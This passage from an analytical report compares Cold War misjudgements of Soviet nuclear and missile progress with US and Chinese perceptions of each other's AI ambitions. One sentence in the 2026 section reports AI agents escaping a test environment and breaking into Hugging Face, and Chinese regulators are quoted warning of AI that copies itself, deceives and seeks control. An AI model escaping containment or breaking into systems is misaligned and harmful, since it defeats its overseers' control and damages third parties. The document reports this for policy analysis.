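The American and British scientists who built the first atomic bomb thought they were in a race with Germany, and many feared they were losing. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. According to HistoryNet, the Allies knew German physicists had begun uranium research two years before the Americans. Germany also controlled a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which is used in some nuclear reactors. After Allied commandos and bombers damaged the plant, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

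All of this was true, but it did not show that Germany was building a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Their physicists continued their research, but Germany never built an industry like that of the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme. The Allies did not know about this decision. They judged Germany by what its scientists could do, and were alarmed because those scientists included the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg.

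General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, into Europe with the advancing armies to find out how far Germany had progressed toward atomic weapons. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists at the university. The scientists would not talk, but they had left their papers behind. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research.

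The Allies had risked lives to sabotage the Norwegian plant, and fear of a German bomb had persuaded many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. The project continued after the Allies learned that this fear was groundless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because Germany was no longer a threat, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By then the American government had other uses for the bomb, in the war against Japan and in its dealings with the Soviet Union. A government that starts a programme out of fear of a rival may continue it after learning that the fear was mistaken.

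German nuclear scientists badly underestimated the Allies. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When the news of Hiroshima came, several at first refused to believe it. They understood what an atomic bomb would mean, but had not thought anyone could build one during the war.

### Flyorov's letter and the Soviet spies

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the military, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to the news site Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on atomic weapons. He had a personal reason to notice the silence, because no American had responded when he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin recalled,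 according to Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

Flyorov was right that the United States was working on a bomb, but the absence of published uranium research was weaker evidence than it now seems. Papers on uranium had stopped appearing in mid-1940, according to Boris Dyakov's history of Flyorov's institute. American physicists had begun withholding their results as a precaution, while their government was spending very little on fission. A Soviet reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion that summer would have been more than a year too early.

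Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, and then to Stalin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Dyakov reports that one of Flyorov's letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science in the wartime government, but that nobody knows what became of the originals.

Spies probably mattered more. By October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of a secret British report on the military use of atomic energy. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit such reports with awakening the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists. But the government did not order the Academy of Sciences to set up a nuclear laboratory until September 1942, and Dyakov dates the real start of work to the spring of 1943. Soviet leaders had good information long before they did much about it, though the country's fight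 for survival explains much of the delay.

Soviet leaders gave the atomic bomb limited attention in 1945. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's research, the spy Klaus Fuchs had reported that the United States planned to test a bomb on 10 July 1945 and use it against Japan if the test succeeded. Yet Stalin, his security chief Lavrenty Beria and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov did not understand how much the bomb would soon matter in international relations. In this report's terms, they had little strategic awareness despite excellent intelligence about American progress.

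### Potsdam

At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first American test, President Harry Truman told Stalin about the bomb without calling it atomic. No official record of the conversation has been found, but Truman wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*, that he mentioned a new weapon "of unusual destructive force" and that Stalin showed no special interest. When Winston Churchill, who had watched from about five yards away, asked how it had gone, Truman replied that Stalin "never asked a question."

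Churchill wrote in his memoirs that he was sure Stalin had no idea of the significance of what he had been told. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, thought the same and still did in 1958. On the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library, Truman wrote that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!"

American and British leaders at the 1945 Potsdam conference misjudged what Stalin knew about the atomic bomb. He had learned of the American project three years before Truman did, according to the US Department of Energy's scientific information office (OSTI). Molotov recalled that when Truman mentioned a new weapon, the Soviet delegation understood at once which one he meant and thought he was trying to shock them. Marshal Georgy Zhukov remembered Stalin telling Molotov that evening that they must talk to Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up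 the work. In *How Much Did Stalin Know?*, Gordin accepts Zhukov's account and infers that Truman had probably accelerated the Soviet bomb.

It is harder to say whether Stalin already grasped what the bomb would do to the balance of power. Gordin, a historian of science, warns that Molotov's memoirs are unreliable, because Molotov placed himself in a conversation where nobody else saw him. The New York Review of Books mentions some doubt about whether Stalin took in the news at all. If Holloway is right, Truman and Churchill, who judged Stalin by his face, were wrong about what he knew but closer to the truth about how well he understood the bomb's importance. Stalin had good reason to look bored either way, because an informed question might have exposed his spies.

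The bombing of Hiroshima removed Soviet doubts about the atomic bomb. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, to ask for whatever he liked, and money and materials that had been scarce during the war became available at once.

Truman's error seems to have had a modest effect at the conference. The Office of the Historian notes that historians often attribute his firmness in the negotiations to his belief that the bomb improved his bargaining position. Stalin already knew about the bomb, and he held firm too. The conversation also did not make the bomb common knowledge. Stalin knew that Truman had it, but Truman left Potsdam unaware that Stalin knew. Truman had left his interpreter behind so that the remark would seem casual, which made it easy for Stalin to respond as if it were.

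### The date of the first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, nobody in Washington could reasonably doubt that Stalin wanted a bomb. American officials had to estimate when he would get one, and most were wrong by years.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Groves | In 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| 1946 | The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | About 1951 |
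| October 1946 | American intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | By January 1951 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, on 20 September, the CIA repeated its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953, in a paper cited by Burr (2009). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) mistakenly says that the CIA last repeated this estimate five days before the test.

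Steury, a CIA historian, shows how the forecasts went wrong. Soviet secrecy kept analysts from following the research, so they estimated how much uranium the country had. Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% uranium, compared with at least 50% in ore available to the United States. The Americans and British had also bought up foreign supplies, and export controls covered the equipment needed to process uranium. The analysts concluded that shortages would hold the Soviet project back. With further study, their estimates became more precise but less accurate.

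They had evidence to the contrary. From December 1946, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium. Shipping papers confirmed that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium plant.

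The analysts noticed that a programme of this size needed more uranium than they thought the Soviet Union had. They concluded that the programme was going badly, when they could have raised their estimate of Soviet uranium. That estimate relied on surveys made before the war, which had missed deposits in the Urals that Soviet miners were by then working.

The CIA watched some of the wrong equipment too. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, it tracked Soviet heavy water production without knowing that the Soviets had chosen to make plutonium in a graphite reactor. Until at least 1950, its analysts also assumed that Soviet spies had learned nothing useful from the Manhattan Project. Burr says espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

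Better access to secrets did not produce better forecasts. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* finds that people who knew more classified information tended to expect a later Soviet bomb. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was partly right, since a shortage of uranium and weak industry slowed the Soviets most. But he did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to put the bomb before food and housing.

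Groves said in September 1945 that the industrial work would take five years with a major effort and seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. His forecast of Soviet progress depended on how badly he thought Stalin wanted the bomb. Misjudging a rival's awareness can therefore lead a state to misjudge the rival's progress.

### Preventive war during the monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, some Americans discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war if Moscow refused international control of atomic energy. Truman never adopted the idea of a preventive attack, and NSC 68, the government's major review of strategy in April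 1950, rejected it.

The United States had strong reasons besides morality not to launch a preventive attack. It had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. But the mistaken forecasts may also have encouraged restraint. In July 1948 the CIA thought the American monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted only about fourteen months. Officials who expected five more years could put off an appalling decision. Groves, who had bluntly stated the case for preventive attack, had also given one of the longest forecasts, so by his own estimate an attack was not urgent.

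If so, an error about progress made war less likely. This is speculation, because officials might have done the same with a correct forecast. But it fits the argument that a declining power is most tempted to fight when it expects a sudden change.

Soviet leaders worried about a preventive attack and tried to manage what Americans believed. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov announced that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin explains that it suited Moscow to deter an attack by claiming a bomb it did not have, and then to keep quiet about the real one until it had built a stockpile. An analyst who took Soviet statements at face value would have misjudged the program both before and after the test.

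The Soviets kept their nuclear test secret to avoid spurring the American weapons programme, but the United States detected it. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and further samples confirmed a nuclear explosion. Truman announced it on 23 September. According to Burr, the discovery was one of the reasons that NSC 68 called for massive military spending.

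### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Americans made the opposite mistake and greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles. On 4 October 1957 a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The same type of rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had known that a launch was likely before the end of the year. The public had not known this, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen dangerously behind.

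American intelligence analysts knew that the first Soviet intercontinental missile worked, but they had to guess how quickly Soviet factories could build more. Some estimated that there would be hundreds by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these estimates by boasting that his country was producing missiles like sausages. But the missile was huge, slow to fuel and very expensive to base, so his government deployed only a handful while it waited for a better one.

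Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had found no large missile force in the parts of the Soviet Union they photographed, but they had left much of the country uncovered, and he did not want to reveal the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. When his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that no gap existed, the White House disowned the remark.

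Satellite photographs led the United States to lower its estimate of Soviet missile strength. In August 1960 it recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. As coverage grew, analysts could check the places where large missiles might be based, especially along railway lines. In June 1961 they still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force held to a higher figure.

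Kennedy had already speeded up American missile programmes when, in October 1961, his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, declared publicly that even after a Soviet attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. Khrushchev now knew that Washington had seen through his boasts. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to repair the weakness this had exposed.

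Both governments fully understood the importance of long-range missiles. The Americans were wrong only about how many the Soviets had, and understanding the missiles' importance better would not have corrected that. Their understanding probably made matters worse, because officials who knew what a Soviet lead would mean were reluctant to assume that it did not exist.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

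An American official who expects a shortage of advanced chips to keep China behind is reasoning much as the CIA did about Soviet uranium in 1947. Both forecasts rely on a material being scarce and on export controls working. Chinese developers may find ways to do more with worse chips, as Soviet engineers did with poor ore. The official could still be right, because uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it, whereas advanced chip factories have to be built.

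A nuclear test leaves evidence that no other event can produce. The first 111 alerts from the US detection system had natural causes such as earthquakes, but laboratories could tell that the debris from alert 112 came from a bomb. An AI developer could reach a critical capability without releasing anything into the air, and foreign experts who heard about it might disagree about what it was. AI systems are also harder to count than missiles. Corona satellites could count missiles because each missile needed a large launch site, but one data centre can run many copies of a model.

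Hiroshima also showed every government on the same day how important the bomb was. Spies' reports alone had not convinced Stalin. There may never be such a demonstration of AI, or it may come only when the leading state's advantage is already decisive. Stalin had four years to respond because the United States had few bombs in 1945 and could not exploit its monopoly quickly. A government that understood superintelligence only after seeing it used might have much less time.

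Commercial competition makes AI progress easier to follow in some ways. AI companies sell access to their models and advertise what the models can do, whereas Soviet bomb designers published nothing about their weapons and had no customers. A rival is unlikely to misjudge progress by four years when it can buy the product. But routine sales give no clear sign of a decision like Stalin's in August 1945, when he committed the Soviet state to building an atomic bomb with whatever resources it took.

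Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Fuchs's reports saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A state that stole the weights of an advanced AI model could use the model as soon as it ran them on suitable chips. A sound estimate that a rival was two years behind could therefore become wrong overnight, and the victim might not know about the theft.

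In a brief comparison, Gordin says he thinks forecasting the Soviet bomb in the 1940s was easier than forecasting AGI is now. The American forecasters were watching one country and one technology, which they already knew how to build. But they often failed to specify whether "having the bomb" meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so people could keep saying "five years" from 1945 to 1949 without noticing that they meant different things. Forecasts of AGI have the same fault, and nobody has yet built an AGI to show what the term should mean.

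## What Chinese and American leaders appear to believe

The simple game used an illustrative value for p, the leader's estimate of how likely its rival was to be aware. A real official would have to estimate p from speeches, plans, company announcements and secret reports. The public evidence grew quickly in 2026, but much of it concerns the danger of losing control of AI. Deterrence depends more on what leaders think superintelligence would do to the balance of power.

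### Fear of losing control and fear of domination

A government may fear that AI will escape human control. It may also believe that a state in full control of a superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. It can hold either belief without the other, and the two lead to different behaviour. Proof that American laboratories were careful would reassure a Chinese leader who feared only a loss of control, but it would alarm one who feared American domination, because a superintelligence is more useful as a weapon if Washington can control it.

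China could sabotage an American AI project because its leaders fear losing control of AI or because they fear American domination. A leader worried only about control might settle for shared safety standards and might also slow China's own projects. A leader worried about domination would want to stop the American project or overtake it. An official who warns that AI might escape control has not yet shown strategic awareness, which concerns the balance of power.

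Who is speaking also matters. Xi and Trump can order an attack or forbid one, and a security minister influences what they hear. A company founder has investors to impress, and a scholar may publish an opinion that no minister shares.

### The case that Beijing puts applications first

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ plan. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) calls it an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The plan's main targets are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without building the world's most capable model.

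Under science, the plan includes automated research and engineering, which fits this picture less neatly because it is close to the capability Hendrycks proposed as MAIM's red line. But the same document also covers smart homes and elderly care, and nothing in Cowhig's summary suggests that the State Council saw such automation as a source of power over other states.

Several foreign specialists largely take the plan at face value. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see many races, while Americans see only one, and care most about manufacturing, humanoid robots and other uses. A China specialist on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* draws the same contrast and describes the American goal as "some kind of almost machine god". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), a researcher at Cambridge,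 argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one.

Some Chinese scholars reject the idea of superintelligence on theoretical grounds. In June 2026 the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that AI is a new tool of production, in the Marxist sense, with no consciousness or judgment of its own. He rejected descriptions of it as "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He also warned that panic about machines replacing people, and blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgment. An official who accepted this view would think the Americans had misunderstood the technology.

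Jiang Yuhao, another Chinese scholar, doubts even the economic case. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that heavy investment in AI has brought few productivity gains outside the information technology sector, especially in the United States.

Less is known about what Chinese officials say in private. In 2024, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials found such risks rather abstract and not very relevant to how AI was spreading in China. He called them less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI is coming and will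 transform the world.

The Chinese delegates in Geneva may have meant what they said, but they may also have hoped to trade safety talks for chips, or lacked instructions to say anything else. In any case, the Geneva talks are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders understand AI's strategic importance, because the dispute there was about humans losing control of AI. A Chinese official could consider that danger theoretical because he expected a superintelligence to obey its makers and win wars for them.

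Scarcity might explain much of this record. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also short of money. When he spoke to the paper in 2026, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A government in this position would have good reason to promote factory software and robots even if it badly wanted superintelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims of a lack of interest in AGI. He thinks China fell behind because it could not keep up, not by choice.

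### Evidence of larger ambitions

Some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence much as American ones do. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and set out a path to superintelligence that ends with AI improving itself. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). Tang called this the "Touch High Project" and promised large sums for research into how AI makes decisions.

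jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, adds that the same company (also known as Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. If that is right, they expect AI to match people but have thought less about AI that far surpasses them. The difference matters for deterrence, because a government that expected AI only to match human workers would hardly risk war with a nuclear power to stop it.

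Leaders in Chinese AI are frank about their limits. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a discussion held in Beijing that January, in which Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese teams quickly master anything others have shown to be possible. He thought China may lack enough people willing to take very risky bets on new approaches. He also named the machines that print advanced chips as a main bottleneck.

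Because of these companies, the Chinese government has very likely heard the case for superintelligence, but it has not necessarily accepted it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state has directed computing power towards particular applications and away from the broader effort that AGI would need. If so, Chinese officials have so far backed the AI+ plan over their companies' more ambitious goals.

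Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe Chinese work on general AI that does not rely mainly on large language models, including brain-inspired designs and robots that learn by acting in the world. Some of these approaches might need fewer chips, so a chip shortage is weaker evidence that China lacks interest in general AI. But the existence of this research does not show what political leaders expect from it.

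Efforts to copy American models are also hard to interpret. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil them, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the campaigns. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* treats attempts at theft and copying as a sign that China ultimately seeks similar capabilities. China probably does, but the copying alone doesn't show this, because a company that only wanted to sell a better chatbot would copy the same models.

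Chinese officials believe that AI will change warfare. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In September 2026, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cited the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. The military advantage he described is of a familiar kind. Radar and precision missiles also gave armies the initiative, and their rivals learned to live with them or built their own. Chen did not suggest that one AI system could permanently settle the contest between great powers.

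### Ambiguous words in both languages

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean general-purpose AI. *Tongyong* describes something with many uses, so the phrase can refer to both a hypothetical machine that matches humans at everything and an ordinary chatbot that can write letters and check computer code. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translating this as "artificial general intelligence" makes the Politburo appear to have joined a race to AGI, but it may have meant general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

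Chinese has a less ambiguous term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能 (*chaoji rengong zhineng*). In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a conversation on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. The interviewer, Peng Fei, remarked that people speak of *tongyong* AI with enthusiasm, and contrasted this with how they speak of the super kind. The distinction was therefore familiar enough to appear in a mass newspaper. When an official document mentions only *tongyong* AI, a reader should not assume that it refers to superintelligence.

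English now has a similar problem. Trump suggested to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that AI might be called "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews.

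Before September 2026, American documents used "superintelligence" to mean machines far beyond human ability. Now the word also appears in routine documents about software. When Trump said in November that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence", he meant that it led in AI. Officials in Beijing seem to have understood this. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson treating the change as a matter of terminology and saying that China "respects the U.S. formulation". Now that the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, they could discuss "super intelligence" without establishing whether either believes in superintelligence in the older sense.

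### How Chinese statements changed during 2026

In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources and copy itself without human help, develop self-awareness, and then compete with humanity for control. This contrasts with the dismissive attitude of the delegates in Geneva a year earlier. Opinion may have changed, or technical regulators and diplomats may never have agreed.

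In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company limited access to it. In May the Los Angeles Times described alarm over the model in both Washington and Beijing. Remler said it impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". According to Mint, the Chinese government pushed domestic companies to match the model, and in August Z.AI claimed to have done so.

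China's response to Anthropic's Mythos comes closest, of all the events of 2026, to showing what Chinese leaders do when they think an American AI system threatens their security. They seem to have noticed quickly and tried to catch up, and there is no public sign that they tried to sabotage Anthropic. But they feared Mythos as a weapon against computer networks, and a defender can repair those. A government could take that threat very seriously without thinking that a later model might end its independence.

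On 17 July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a commentary on the speech that gave little sign of concern about runaway AI. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, narrow information diets and misuse of data.

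The tone changed within a week. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published an article signed Zhong Yan that explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. Zhong wrote that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. But he blamed the United States for letting the market lead and giving safety too little attention, and he ruled out giving up AI development.

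Chinese scholars had gone further. At a forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute there, said that the risk of AI replacing humans and driving them extinct had always existed, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026). Zeng has warned about such dangers for years, so his remarks are better evidence of what people can say publicly in China than of a change in official thinking.

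Chen's essay appeared on 13 September in a magazine run by the cyberspace regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. The Chinese text lists six:

- Hostile forces could use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and undermine the political system.
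- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.
- Foreign spies can gather secrets on a larger scale, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data abroad.
- Countries that lead in AI use national security as a pretext to restrict others and monopolise the technology.
- Opaque algorithms and unclear responsibility create problems for society and the law.
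- AI is transforming warfare.

None of the six dangers is AI escaping human control. The first four concern what people, mostly foreigners, do with AI. Only the fifth is mainly about faults in the technology itself, and they are of a kind that regulators routinely handle.

Chen writes more about power than about runaway AI. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI the "main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena of rivalry between major powers. He comes closer to strategic awareness than most Chinese officials quoted in public, but he also describes AI as a strategic industry and endorses an approach centred on applications. A minister might write this way because he had never considered a single decisive breakthrough, or because he expected one and wanted to hide his concern.

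The regulator updated its framework the next day. Mint reports that the 2026 edition describes AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. Companies had already observed these abilities in their models, whereas the most dramatic passage of the 2025 edition was about the future.

According to jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* warned on 16 November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language about existential risk so far in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion, since it announced no policy change and did not call for slower development.

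The term the journal used, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), is also ambiguous. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means the rapid self-improvement that Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The warning about human survival is clear either way, but those readers may never connect the term with one state's lead over another.

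On 1 December, two weeks after *Qiushi*'s warning, *People's Daily* ran an article on safe and controllable AI by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control and mentioned systems escaping that control, along with malicious use and a long list of ordinary problems, such as fake images and model hallucinations. He did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. One article by a provincial scholar is weak evidence, but it suggests that *Qiushi*'s warning had not become the standard line.

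Chinese leaders seem to have become more worried about losing control of AI during 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that the subject appears more and more often in official speeches and documents. The record contains no comparable series of statements about a decisive military advantage.

Engineers in the leading Chinese laboratories may be less worried than the regulators. Some told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat looks distant, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that Americans may see more dangerous things because they work with more advanced systems. If so, a country that falls behind could also be slower to become aware of the dangers, and MAIM depends on that awareness.

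### What Washington believes

American officials are the ones usually accused of wanting a monopoly on superintelligence. Trump's many statements about AI have mostly been about winning and growth. In September 2026 he dismissed calls to put "brakes" on the technology as a hoax. According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he also said he would "rather not integrate" with China because a country in the lead does not open its work to others.

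At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and credited it with prosperity around the world. He said it was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

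Trump's comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution, if he meant it, suggests that he does not expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power within months. Industrialisation made some countries far stronger than others, but it took generations, and many countries industrialised. His insistence on keeping a large lead and sharing nothing is consistent with wanting a monopoly on AI, but he would probably take the same position on steel, so it is weak evidence that he sees AI as exceptional.

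The Los Angeles Times reported in September that American officials were divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, and that some senior officials doubted anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. It also reported that frontier models had frightened parts of the administration, which changed course over the summer and backed a loose federal framework for their release. A few months before the article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had summed up the prevailing logic among policymakers as a "winner-takes-all race" that America must speed up to win.

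Officials who think in Mehta's terms come close to strategic awareness, but they do not always see superintelligence as the prize. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) makes the broadest version of the argument, that American economic and military dominance would evaporate if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. It groups AI with driverless cars, drones, solar power and batteries. The fear is of losing a whole industrial competition, which might happen slowly and leave a country many chances to recover.

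American policy also fits more than one belief. Restrictions on chip exports could serve to prevent a Chinese superintelligence, slow Chinese weapons programmes or protect American companies. The government signed a voluntary safety agreement with the leading AI companies in September, and the order that renamed AI was partly an attempt to bring scattered state laws under federal oversight. Both measures fit the belief that AI is a promising and somewhat dangerous industry. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, still thought it necessary in September to urge Washington to treat superintelligence as a core threat to national security.

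The strongest American statements about power come from companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, said that nobody can "do safety from second place". Anthropic would benefit from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make Amodei or Heck insincere. A Chinese analyst who took their words for government policy would overestimate Washington's awareness, just as an American could overestimate Beijing's by listening to Tang Jie.

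The American and Chinese governments have partly swapped positions on runaway AI. In Geneva, the Americans raised the danger and the Chinese considered it academic. By late 2026, the American president had called the danger a hoax, while the Chinese Communist Party's leading journal was warning of a threat to human survival.

### How each side reads the other

An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's essay accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks of AI. This is valuable evidence if the official had secret information about what Chinese leaders say to each other. But the newspaper describes the essay as a warning about runaway AI, which is not among Chen's six risks. The official may have known of private fears that went beyond the essay, or the official or the journalists may have read into it the danger that Americans were discussing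 that week.

Other readers interpreted Chen's essay differently. Bloomberg concluded that he sees AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry, which is much closer to his list. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), a report in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, emphasised regulation. Readers differed this much over a published essay by a named minister, so officials cannot expect much agreement about a private remark or an intercepted message.

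Americans also disagree about whether China's emphasis on applications is genuine. Sullivan believes it largely is. Sheehan says that Americans who are convinced AGI will transform the world often suspect Beijing's stated policy is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". They find it hard to believe that anyone could see the same technology and not want AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja made a milder version of this assumption when they advised treating Chinese analysts as equally alert.

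Remler and Chan interpret China's growing concern about controlling AI differently. Chan thinks China is more willing to discuss an agreement, partly because it seems to be falling further behind. Remler accepts that the Communist Party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI, but calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially from a position of weakness. The Los Angeles Times also describes earlier negotiations, over trade and cyberattacks, in which China's claims to be behind helped it win terms that Washington later regretted. Americans who remember those negotiations may discount even sincere Chinese warnings.

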